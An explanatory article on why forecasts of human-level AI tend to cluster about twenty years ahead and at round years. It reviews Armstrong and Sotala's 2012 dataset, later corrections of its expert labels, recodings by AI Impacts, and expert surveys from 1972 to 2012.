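# Why predictions of human-level AI cluster about twenty years ahead and at round years

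## What does it mean for predictions of AI to cluster?

Since 1950, computer scientists, philosophers, journalists and futurists have published dates by which they expected a machine to match human intelligence. These dates often fall about twenty years after the prediction was made, whether that was in 1960 or in 2010, and they are often round years, such as 2030 or 2050. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contains the best-known statement of the twenty-year pattern. It reports that, in a set of 95 predictions, the most common forecast from both experts and non-experts was a wait of 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups were using similar psychological procedures to arrive at a date.

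If that suspicion is right, we can learn little about AI from the forecasts, because the forecasters started from a familiar number rather than from anything they knew about machines. But "clustering" can refer to several patterns, and some of them are compatible with careful forecasting.

### The terms

Human-level AI means, roughly, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, but forecasters define it differently. Armstrong and Sotala counted predictions of a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI scientists about a system able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, proposed a stricter definition. Under it, the machine must match the median-skilled worker in 95% of the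 occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost (Muehlhauser 2016). Someone who means 70% of occupations, at human cost, is forecasting a different event and may well name a different year. Muehlhauser complained that forecasters rarely define the event this closely, so forecasts that seem to disagree may be about different events.

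The predicted year is the year in which a forecaster says human-level AI will arrive, or the year by which they give it a 50% chance of arriving. The horizon is the predicted year minus the year of the prediction. If someone says in 2010 that human-level AI will exist by 2040, the predicted year is 2040 and the horizon is thirty years.

"Median forecast" has two meanings, and surveys use both at once. Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. Each scientist's 50% year is a median in the first sense, because the scientist thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it. The median in the second sense is the middle answer among all the scientists, which was 2050 for the 50% question. The mean answer was 2072, because a few very late dates raise the mean without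 changing the median.

Most published predictions are not stated as probabilities, so comparing them requires turning sentences into years. Armstrong did this by hand for the 2012 paper. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, the 50% year if there was one, and the median expert's date if the source reported a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superhuman machine, or for one slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged. He also had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. Reading such a phrase as a range can halve the predicted wait, because the midpoint is then used.

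Anchoring, finally, is the tendency to keep a judgment too close to a number that the judge started from or had just seen. In the classic demonstration, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Participants who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question. Predictions of AI could be anchored in the same way. Suppose a researcher has heard "twenty years" throughout her career. Asked in 2015 when human-level AI will arrive, she starts from 2035, thinks about the obstacles and moves to 2040, when she would have said 2060 if she had considered the same obstacles afresh. Her anchor could also be a widely quoted year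 or her own last answer.

### Three patterns

The first pattern is a fixed horizon. Forecasters say "in twenty years", and two decades later their successors say the same. The second is a fixed year, where forecasters keep saying "by 2050" as time passes. The third is a preference for round numbers, which can affect the horizon (twenty years rather than twenty-three) or the year (2050 rather than 2047).

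A fixed horizon and a fixed year can be distinguished by plotting the predicted year, Y, against the year of the prediction, T, and fitting a straight line. The horizon, H, is Y − T. The slope of the line is the number of years by which the predicted year moves for each year that passes. If the horizon is fixed at, say, 20 years, then Y = T + 20 and the slope is 1. If the predicted year is fixed, the slope is 0 and the horizon shrinks by one year per year. With a slope of 0.5, the predicted year moves six months later each year, so the horizon shrinks by six months per year. A negative slope means that forecasters are bringing their dates forward.

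The table shows what three imaginary forecasters would predict. One always says "twenty years", another always says 2050, and the third adds twenty years to the current year and rounds to the nearest decade. Horizons are in brackets.

| Year of prediction | Always "in twenty years" | Always "by 2050" | Twenty years ahead, to the nearest decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | 2023 (20) | 2050 (47) | 2020 (17) |
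| 2008 | 2028 (20) | 2050 (42) | 2030 (22) |
| 2013 | 2033 (20) | 2050 (37) | 2030 (17) |
| 2018 | 2038 (20) | 2050 (32) | 2040 (22) |
| 2023 | 2043 (20) | 2050 (27) | 2040 (17) |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 1 on average, in steps |

Between 2008 and 2013, the forecaster in the last column seems to hold a firm view about 2030, and data from those years alone would give a slope of 0. Over two decades the slope is 1. So if forecasters like round dates, a short run of data can make a fixed horizon look like a fixed year. Converting between horizons and years can also hide the rounding. "Twenty years", said in 2013, points to 2033, which is not a round year, while the forecaster who always picks round years has horizons of 22 and 17 years, which look calculated.

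For real forecasts, Muehlhauser judged by eye, from a chart of published predictions and surveys, that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year, a slope of about 1. This slope describes forecasters as a group, and it could arise even if no individual ever changed their prediction. If the optimists of one generation all say 1980 and those of the next all say 2020, the combined record slopes upwards.

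### Five well-known predictions

A few famous predictions turn up in almost every account of the subject, often in a form that the originals do not quite support.

Turing (1950) made two predictions in one paragraph. The first concerned his imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that "in about fifty years' time" computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected that "at the end of the century" people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Passing a five-minute test requires much less than doing the full range of human intellectual work, so the first prediction counts as a forecast of human-level AI only on a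 generous reading. Its horizon of fifty years and its target year of 2000 are both round numbers. Because Turing was writing in 1950, each follows from the other, and we can't tell from the sentence which he thought of first.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, used a round horizon when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. The *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page, lists this as a 1965 prediction for 1985, which is how it usually appears. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the sources for a companion study of past forecasts, dates it to 1960, which makes the predicted year 1980. The slip shows that repeating a relative date five years later moves the predicted year by five years, even though nobody has made a new forecast. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, since the same passage leaves people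 with a comparative advantage in rough physical environments, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. That doubt seems fair but not decisive, because people can keep a comparative advantage in some tasks even if machines can do all of them.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, so by 2028. In a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book appeared, he expected robots with human intelligence to become common within fifty years, by 2038. Lists of failed predictions often give 2010 as the roboticist's forecast for human-level AI, as does the wiki, but that year comes from a narrower claim about hardware. Moravec reckoned that if computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would by then have the processing power that a humanlike machine required.

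Eleven years later, in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities for 2040. His horizon had gone from forty years to forty-one, which gives a slope close to 1. By his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the date changed because he redid the calculation in the 1990s to include the actual progress of computers, and because he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. Such choices may leave room for a forecaster to prefer whichever method gives a comfortable date, but the slope does not show whether that happened.

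I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines, is a clearer example of one person whose predictions stayed about twenty years ahead. Muehlhauser collected his statements. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of the explosion in science that such machines would set off, and in 1970 he gave about 1994, plus or minus ten years, for the ultraintelligent machine. His central estimates were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead.

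In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", based largely on the trend in computer hardware. He conceded that, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for thirty years. (Platt's law, the half-joking rule that AI is always thirty years off, is named after him.) To avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. These are fixed dates, and both are multiples of five. His prediction is a good test of the coding rules because it can be read in three ways. Read as an end-date, "within thirty years" gives 2023 and a horizon of 30. Read as a range starting in 1993, it gives a midpoint of 2008 and a horizon of 15. The explicit range gives 2017 and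 a horizon of 24. Two of the three readings would count towards a cluster at 15 to 25 years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the standard example of a forecaster who keeps to a fixed year. He told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that in 1999 he had predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI, would arrive by the same year. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* repeated the date for the Turing test, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records, and predicted a larger upheaval around 2045. He kept to 2029 in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), when Elon Musk and others were naming 2025 or 2026. His predicted date was therefore thirty years away in 1999, twenty-four in 2005 and five in 2024, and at the end of 2026 it is three years away. What he predicts for 2029 may have changed,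 however. In the radio interview he spoke of a computer that can do basically anything a human can do. JD Supra, a legal trade publication, interprets the 2024 book as requiring much more, a machine equal to the best human experts in every field, and attributes his decision not to choose an earlier date to that strict standard.

Excluding Good, and using each man's earliest date for the event and end-dates throughout, the horizons are 50 years for Turing, 20 for Simon, 40 for Moravec, 30 for Vinge and 30 for Kurzweil, all whole numbers of decades. Only two of the predicted years end in a zero or a five: Turing's 2000, predicted in 1950, and Simon's 1980, predicted in 1960. A straight line fitted to the five predicted years against the years of writing has a slope of about 0.85. This slope should carry no weight as evidence, because the predictions are famous partly for being bold or wrong,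 but it shows how easily a few unrelated forecasts can look like a single receding one.

### Evidence or habit

If forecasts followed evidence, a forecaster might tie human-level AI to a trend, such as the falling price of computation, and calculate a calendar year from it. As long as the trend continued as expected, that year should stay roughly the same and the time remaining should shrink. A run of unexpected successes would move the year earlier, and a stall would move it later. People who know the field would also tend to give different answers from people who don't, if their knowledge is relevant to the question.

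If people based their forecasts on a habitual number, they would keep predicting human-level AI about the same number of years ahead, or near the same calendar year, regardless of what had happened in AI research since the last forecast. Specialists and laypeople would give similar answers, and people would predict a different date if the question suggested a different number.

The slope alone does not show whether a forecast comes from reasoning or bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI depends on an insight that has the same chance of arriving each year. After twenty years without it, her expected wait is as long as it was at the start. Her predicted year therefore moves one year later with each year that passes, which gives a slope of 1 without any habit. A slope of 0 can likewise come from a well-founded date or from anchoring to an earlier public statement. Round years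 are even weaker evidence of bias. A forecaster who believes in 2047 but says 2050 is reasonably signaling that the date is approximate, and she shifts it by only three years, whereas anchoring could shift it by decades.

If the dates in a cluster of AI forecasts change with progress in AI but not when the question is reworded, the forecasters are using evidence, even if their numbers are round. If the dates change with the wording but not with progress, the forecasters probably aren't using evidence.

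## How common is a forecast of fifteen to twenty-five years?

The evidence for the twenty-year pattern comes mainly from one collection of statements, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, most of which gave no date. Some were philosophical arguments that machines cannot think, and others were plans for building AI or descriptions of what would follow if someone built it. Armstrong and Sotala could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of the 257, and 34 of those (36%) put it between 16 and 25 years away.

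That figure has held up better than the paper's claim about experts, but it depends heavily on how one interprets the forecasters' statements. Many of the forecasters also knew each other or had answered the same interviewer.

### The original count

In his conference talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) called his method of turning each statement into a single date "somewhat subjective". He added that he had not sorted the predictions by what each forecaster meant by human-level AI, because there were too few to divide.

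In *AI timeline prediction data*, the note released with the data, he offered a version without the dates he had assigned and asked anyone who recoded it to settle on their rules beforehand. The data included a forecast of 2207 that he had made in 2007, which he counted as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by.

Armstrong and Sotala counted expert and non-expert predictions separately. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The labels turned out to be wrong, but this does not change the combined total of 34 out of 95. The paper's abstract gives the range as 15 to 25 years, although the counts cover only the ten whole years from 16 to 25.

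In an earlier post on the same data, Armstrong counted twelve predictions that were more than 75 years ahead. He found that 40% of the rest were 15 to 25 years ahead and 50% were 15 to 30 years ahead. The 15-to-25-year range therefore held about a fifth of these predictions per five years, and the next five years held about a tenth.

A wait of 15 to 25 years was the most common forecast, but almost two-thirds of forecasters named some other distance, and two forecasters could easily differ by 50 years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found a standard deviation of 26 years, even after leaving out every date beyond 2100.

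The claim also became stronger when it was repeated. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster among experts "weak evidence" that they prefer that range. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues described "a strong tendency" in the same 95 predictions.

### How surprising is a third?

Whether 36% is a lot depends on how the predictions would be spread if forecasters did not favour any particular number of years. There is no agreed answer, so this calculation is only an illustration. It uses the 83 predictions of 75 years or less, of which 34 (41%) are in the cluster.

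Suppose first that every whole number of years from 1 to 75 is equally likely. The cluster covers ten of them, so it should hold 10/75 of the predictions, or 13%. That would be about 11 predictions, but the cluster actually holds 34.

An even spread is not very realistic, though, because people tend to think about long waits in ratios. The difference between 10 and 20 years seems large, while 60 and 70 years seem much the same. If predictions are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as many fall between 10 and 20 years as between 20 and 40. On a scale from 1 to 75 years, the share between 15 and 25 years is then ln(25/15) ÷ ln(75/1), or 12%.

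The second baseline oddly puts more than half of all predictions within ten years. Muehlhauser suggested that when there is no clear path to a technology, ten years feels like the soonest reasonable forecast. If the logarithmic scale starts at 10 years instead of 1, the expected share of forecasts between fifteen and twenty-five years rises to ln(25/15) ÷ ln(75/10), or 25%.

| Baseline | Expected share in the cluster | Expected number out of 83 | Standard deviations by which 34 exceeds it |
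| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even, 1 to 75 years | 13% | 11 | 7.4 |
| Logarithmic, 1 to 75 years | 12% | 10 | 8.2 |
| Logarithmic, 10 to 75 years | 25% | 21 | 3.3 |

The cluster exceeds all three baselines, by between 13 and 24 predictions. The last row may slightly understate the excess, because its baseline rules out waits of under ten years and the 83 predictions may include some. Removing them would raise the cluster's observed share.

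The last column exaggerates the surprise because it is calculated as if the 83 predictions were independent and the range had been chosen before anyone looked at the data. The predictions were not independent, and Armstrong had set out to check the folklore that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away. When he plotted the predictions, that range did not fit well, but 15 to 25 years did. A histogram with fifteen five-year bars has fourteen pairs of neighbouring bars, and any pair could have formed the peak. The chance of finding a peak somewhere is therefore up to fourteen times the chance of finding one in a place named in advance. This correction would hardly matter for 83 independent predictions, but it does for a much smaller number.

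### The expert labels

Armstrong and Sotala suspected a shared psychological procedure because the histograms of expert and non-expert forecasts looked almost identical. They concluded that expertise added nothing.

Katja Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala had not compared experts with non-experts. Grace, who worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that their published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had eight columns for how the forecaster had reached the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" column was marked for 62 predictions and unmarked for 33, exactly the sizes of the two groups in the paper.

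As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" meant either that an expert had stated an opinion without further justification or that a non-expert had relied on the opinion of experts. The supposed non-experts therefore included experts who had given a model or an argument. Five people, among them Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were classed as non-experts, and Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine in 1970, was classed as an expert.

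In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake. A misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had led to a false conclusion in the 2012 paper. He still did not accept that the experts' predictions were reliable, because the experts disagreed widely with one another, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research suggested that expertise would be very hard to develop in a field where forecasters get so little feedback.

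Those are good reasons to doubt that the experts' dates are accurate, but they don't support the point of the comparison, that experts and laypeople share a habit. The wide disagreement is even slight evidence against a shared habit, since people who all started from "twenty years" and adjusted too little should have given dates that were closer together.

The mislabelled column does contain some information about anchoring. If it means what Grace thought, about two-thirds of the 95 predictions rested only on somebody's judgment. A year earlier, in *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) had looked for the reasoning behind the dates, found only a little, and guessed that most of the dates were close to gut reactions.

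The 33 other predictions clustered slightly more, at 39% against 34%. They should have clustered less if giving reasons kept forecasters from falling back on a habitual number. But this is a poor test, because the 33 also include restatements of earlier predictions and entries whose method was unclear, and because people like Kurzweil gave much the same date whether or not they mentioned the calculation behind it. Grace thought the division too close to random to support any useful conclusion.

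### A recount by group

AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters into researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Grace's colleague Paul Christiano did most of the sorting quickly, using his own knowledge of the people and some online searches. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) reports that Christiano did not think he had looked at the dates while sorting, although he probably knew some of them.

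After the error was found, Armstrong recounted the predictions using these groups, and Grace published his recount with her correction. He gave only percentages, so the numbers of predictions in the table are the smallest whole numbers that fit them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% (7 of 13) | 8% (1 of 13) |
| Other AI researchers | 27% (6 of 22) | 23% (5 of 22) |
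| Futurists | 47% (7 of 15) | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Others | 13% (1 of 8) | 50% (4 of 8) |
| All | 36% (21 of 58) | 22% (13 of 58) |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except the last still tended to favour 10 to 25 years. AGI researchers and futurists were the optimists, and the "others" were the pessimists.

The 36% in the bottom row matches the original 36% only by coincidence. The recount uses a window that is 50% wider, and it uses end dates where the 2012 paper often used midpoints. Armstrong found that 21 of the 45 predictions of 75 years or less (47%) fell in the wider window. That is well above the roughly 20% expected from an even spread over 1 to 75 years, but close to the 45% expected from a logarithmic spread over 10 to 75 years.

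The cluster is also weak among AI researchers outside AGI, the group most readers would call AI experts. Only about a quarter of them predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years, and almost as many predicted more than 75. The difference between them and the AGI researchers could be due to chance. If both groups had the same underlying tendency, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in six with samples this small.

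The groups' median dates also differ. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. It gives about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but each of those medians comes from only six people. For someone writing in 2010, the two researcher medians are 23 and 41 years away, so the typical expert forecast is about twenty years or about forty, depending on which researchers count as experts.

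Specialists and outsiders do give different dates in the corrected data, but it is less clear that knowledge of the field is the cause. The AGI researchers agreed with the futurists and disagreed with the other researchers. Grace pointed out that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose a career in AGI, so AGI researchers would be optimistic even if they knew no more than their colleagues. They might also be underestimating the difficulty of their own project, or be close enough to the work to see something that others had missed. She found that all three explanations fitted the shapes of the groups' distributions about equally well.

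### Midpoints and end dates

AI Impacts changed the data in two ways, with different effects. First, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results that the original dataset had counted as single predictions, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and statements that did not seem to be about general AI. It also removed some entries that the collectors seemed to have gathered in a biased way, and added a few predictions they had missed. This reduced the 95 entries to 65.

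The second change replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI will probably exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which a statement implies that it will probably not exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY, because the speaker has not said when AI will come.

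Removing entries left the median predicted year at 2030 under Armstrong's coding. The new coding moved it to 2037 by minPY and 2033 by maxIY. The means moved further, from 2040 to 2067, but they are a poor guide to the typical forecaster because a single distant date can shift them. One prediction in the collection was for the year 3012, which is enough to raise the mean of 65 predictions by about fifteen years.

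AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a median wait of 30 years by minPY, so the typical horizon was also longer than twenty years.

Armstrong's use of midpoints helps to explain the difference. If a forecaster says that human-level AI will arrive "within forty years", the midpoint of that range is 20 years ahead, but by minPY the forecast is 40 years. Midpoints also turn "within thirty years" into 15 years and "within fifty years" into 25, so all three forecasts count towards the cluster around twenty years, even though the forecasters said thirty, forty and fifty. Armstrong decided such cases one at a time, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but it pushes the results towards the pattern he found.

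AI Impacts objected to midpoints on similar grounds. Someone who says "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean roughly the same date, but a midpoint rule can place their forecasts 50 years apart.

End dates, by contrast, can overstate the wait. A person who is sure that AI will exist by the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, even if she would also have bet on 2100. Someone asked whether there will be AI in 2060 may say yes while privately expecting it in 2030, and her minPY will still be 2060. Given what a forecaster said, her own 50% year could therefore be earlier than her minPY but not later. If midpoints tend to understate the wait and end dates tend to overstate it, the typical forecaster in this collection probably expected human-level AI in twenty to thirty years.

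AI Impacts did not redraw the original histogram using the edited data with Armstrong's dates, so no published count shows how much of the peak at 16 to 25 years remains after the removals alone.

### Who made the predictions

Even a well-coded set of predictions is weak evidence of a general human habit if the forecasters got their ideas from one another. Muehlhauser went through the 65 entries in the edited dataset and found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three groups. Five were forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, from before 1971. Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where people discussed the technological singularity. The other 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, conducted in 2011 and 2012. (That leaves 19 entries. Muehlhauser's own list has 29, which must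 be a slip, because the four numbers have to add up to 65.)

Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they all answered more or less the same questions at about the same time, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the interviews as a survey. The interviews make up a third of the dataset, and on their own they cannot be used to tell whether people favour aistance of about twenty years or favour round years. Someone who told Kruel "2030" or "2035" in 2011 because those are round years would have given a forecast 19 or 24 years ahead, which is inside the cluster, without thinking "about twenty years".

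The futurists present a different problem, because they read and corresponded with one another. In an online discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, one participant had seen no sign that experts in this field listened to each other's predictions, apart from Kurzweil's. Another replied that people can influence each other through background reading without citing it. Muehlhauser's impression supports the second view. He thought Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations from computer hardware had been widely known for years and may have strongly influenced many later expert judgments. If so, some of the agreement between forecasters comes from a shared argument, possibly a bad one, rather than from a habit of saying "twenty years".

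The search probably favoured the same circle. MIRI, which paid for it, had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an active member of the Extropy list. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers from another community, such as machine learning, would have found a rather different set of forecasts. While reading about the history of AI, he came across several forecasts that the collection lacked.

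As a rough illustration, suppose the 83 predictions of 75 years or less in the original data contain only as much information as 20 independent ones. The number 20 is invented, but not absurd for a collection with so many repeated names and shared sources. The cluster's 41% share would then be about 8 predictions out of 20. If waits were spread evenly from 1 to 75 years, the chance of 8 or more falling in the cluster would be about 0.3%, or up to 4% after allowing for the fourteen places where a peak could have appeared. If they were spread logarithmically from 10 to 75 years, the chance would be about 11% even without that allowance.

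## Did the predicted distance stay the same over the decades?

A count that pools sixty years of predictions cannot show whether forecasters in 1965 and 2010 expected human-level AI to be the same number of years away. If the first AI researchers had all said ten years, the futurists of the 1990s forty, and a large group of interviewees in 2011 twenty, the pooled histogram could still peak at twenty. To suspect a habit, we need evidence that people kept saying "twenty years" from one decade to the next.

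Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, thought the predicted distance had stayed about the same. He called the predictions "remarkably consistent over the span" and wrote that modern forecasters expected about the same wait as their mistaken predecessors. The record of predictions up to about 2015 gives his view some support in its last two decades, but much less before then.

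### Before and after 2000

AI Impacts split its edited version of the dataset at 2000, which seemed a natural cutoff for "recent" predictions. It measured each horizon by minPY, its end-date coding. This gave 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from 2000 onwards.

The correlation between the date of a prediction and its horizon was 0.13. A correlation of zero would mean that horizons tended neither to lengthen nor to shorten over time, which corresponds to a slope of 1 when the predicted year is plotted against the year of the prediction. If everyone had predicted the same year, the correlation would have been −1. The horizon therefore seems to have barely changed.

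This correlation is weak evidence of a trend, though. Among sixty predictions with no underlying trend, a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up by chance about one time in three. The forecast for the year 3012 could also account for most of it. If that forecast dates from around 2012, it would produce a correlation of roughly 0.1 on its own, even if the other predictions showed no trend.

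AI Impacts also compared the two periods with cumulative curves, which show what share of forecasters expected human-level AI within any given number of years. The curves for early and late forecasters were never more than about 15 percentage points apart. For example, if half of the late forecasters expected human-level AI within a certain number of years, roughly 35% to 65% of the early ones did.

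AI Impacts judged a gap of that size fairly likely to arise by chance, and the result of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the usual test for comparing two such curves, supports that judgment. With samples of 18 and 41 from the same distribution, a gap of 15 points or more would appear about nine times in ten. But the gap would have to be about 38 points to reach the conventional 5% level. If 80% of early forecasters and only 50% of late ones had expected AI within thirty years, the test would probably have missed the difference. AI Impacts added that the similarity is unsurprising because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

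The pooled curves also hide what happened inside the groups. The table gives the median predicted years, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

| Group | Predictions before 2000 | Predictions since 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers outside AGI | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| AGI researchers | none | 2033 (13) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |
| All | 2024 (18) | 2042 (41) |

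The AI researchers' median predicted year moved 63 years later. The whole collection spans little more than sixty years, so the typical early and late predictions must have been made less than 63 years apart, and the AI researchers' horizon must have grown. The futurists' horizon shrank because their median stayed at about 2030, as it would if they had settled on a fixed year. These changes partly cancel when the groups are pooled. The AGI researchers, who have no counterparts before 2000, also lower the recent pooled horizon.

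Each cell has only seven or eight people, so these results are tentative. But the predicted distance could have stayed constant in the pooled data even if it changed within every group.

### The early optimists

The predictions from before 1980 are the clearest exception in AI Impacts' comparison. All six had horizons shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

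That calculation treats the six as independent, but they were not. At least some of the early AI scientists knew one another's views. When Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. The result also depends on which forecasts are included. Turing's 1950 forecast is not among the six because its horizon was fifty years. Adding it would make six short horizons out of seven, and the chance of at least that many is 6%. There is a fair case for leaving it out, since Turing was predicting success in a five-minute conversation.

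Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and concluded that its founders really were unusually optimistic, and that their optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. He found that some were hopeful because they thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and some because they expected psychologists to work out how people think within a few years. Both ideas were wrong, but short forecasts based on them were not just numbers repeated out of habit.

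Published dates probably exaggerate how common this optimism was, because sceptics seldom gave any. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. A dataset of predicted years can't include a statement like that. Armstrong noticed that people who doubted AI in the early decades tended to call it impossible, while later doubters were more likely to say "in a century or two", which put them in the dataset. The average predicted distance may therefore have grown since the 1960s partly because doubters began to give timescales.

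Press reports also make it harder to tell whether the predicted distance stayed the same. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it. In 1977 his colleague John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years".

### Michie's poll

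The best evidence about early opinion is a poll that is barely represented in the collection. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. It asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level". Michie presented the answers only as samples of subjective opinion, because he knew of no objective basis for a forecast. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives little detail about the method and that Michie may not have run the poll himself.

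By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, but the survey offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the respondents' real median may have been lower.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argued that these answers do not fit the story that success in AI was always twenty years away. Sixty-three people had answered the question, while the original dataset held only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so if the two disagreed, she wrote, the eleven were the outliers. AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic at first, but they soon came to hold something like modern views. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the forecasts could still come true. Now that 2022 has passed, only the 42% who said "more than fifty years" can still be right.

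The original dataset counted the 63 opinions in the 1972 poll as only two predictions: one for the poll itself, and an accidental duplicate under the names of two other researchers who had cited it. Recording the median instead of the individual answers also explains how Armstrong could write that nobody before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years, when more than a third of the people polled had done so.

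Surveys and public statements are not quite comparable. When AI Impacts compared later surveys with published predictions by similar people, the survey respondents gave dates about a decade later, probably because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them. Adjusting for that decade narrows the gap between Michie's respondents and the six early optimists. If many respondents who would have said thirty-five years had to round up to fifty, as Grace thought possible, the gap might almost disappear. Even then, Michie's respondents would not have been more optimistic than most people surveyed since.

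Later surveys are a fairer comparison. The table uses medians from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*.

| Year | Who answered | Number | Median predicted year | Horizon in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | Computer scientists (Michie) | 67 | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | Technology specialists (Bainbridge) | 26 | 2085 | 80 |
| 2006 | AI conference (AI@50) | not given | after 2056 | over 50 |
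| 2007 | Probably futurists (Klein) | 888 | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
| 2009 | AGI conference (AGI-09) | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Conference on the impacts of AGI | 35 | 2050 | 39 |
| 2011–2012 | Kruel's interviewees | 37 | 2035 | about 24 |
| 2012 | AGI conferences (AGI-12) | 72 | 2040 | 28 |

In this table the horizon depends more on who answered than on when they answered. People at AGI events gave about thirty or forty years, and a general AI conference gave more than fifty. The two most similar groups are Michie's computer scientists and the attendees of the AI@50 conference 34 years later. Between those surveys the median date moved from 2022 to some time after 2056, or at least one year later for each year that passed. This is better evidence of a lasting fixed horizon than anything in the individual predictions, but that horizon is about fifty years rather than twenty. The evidence also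 comes from only two surveys, neither of which gives an exact median.

### The argument from failed predictions

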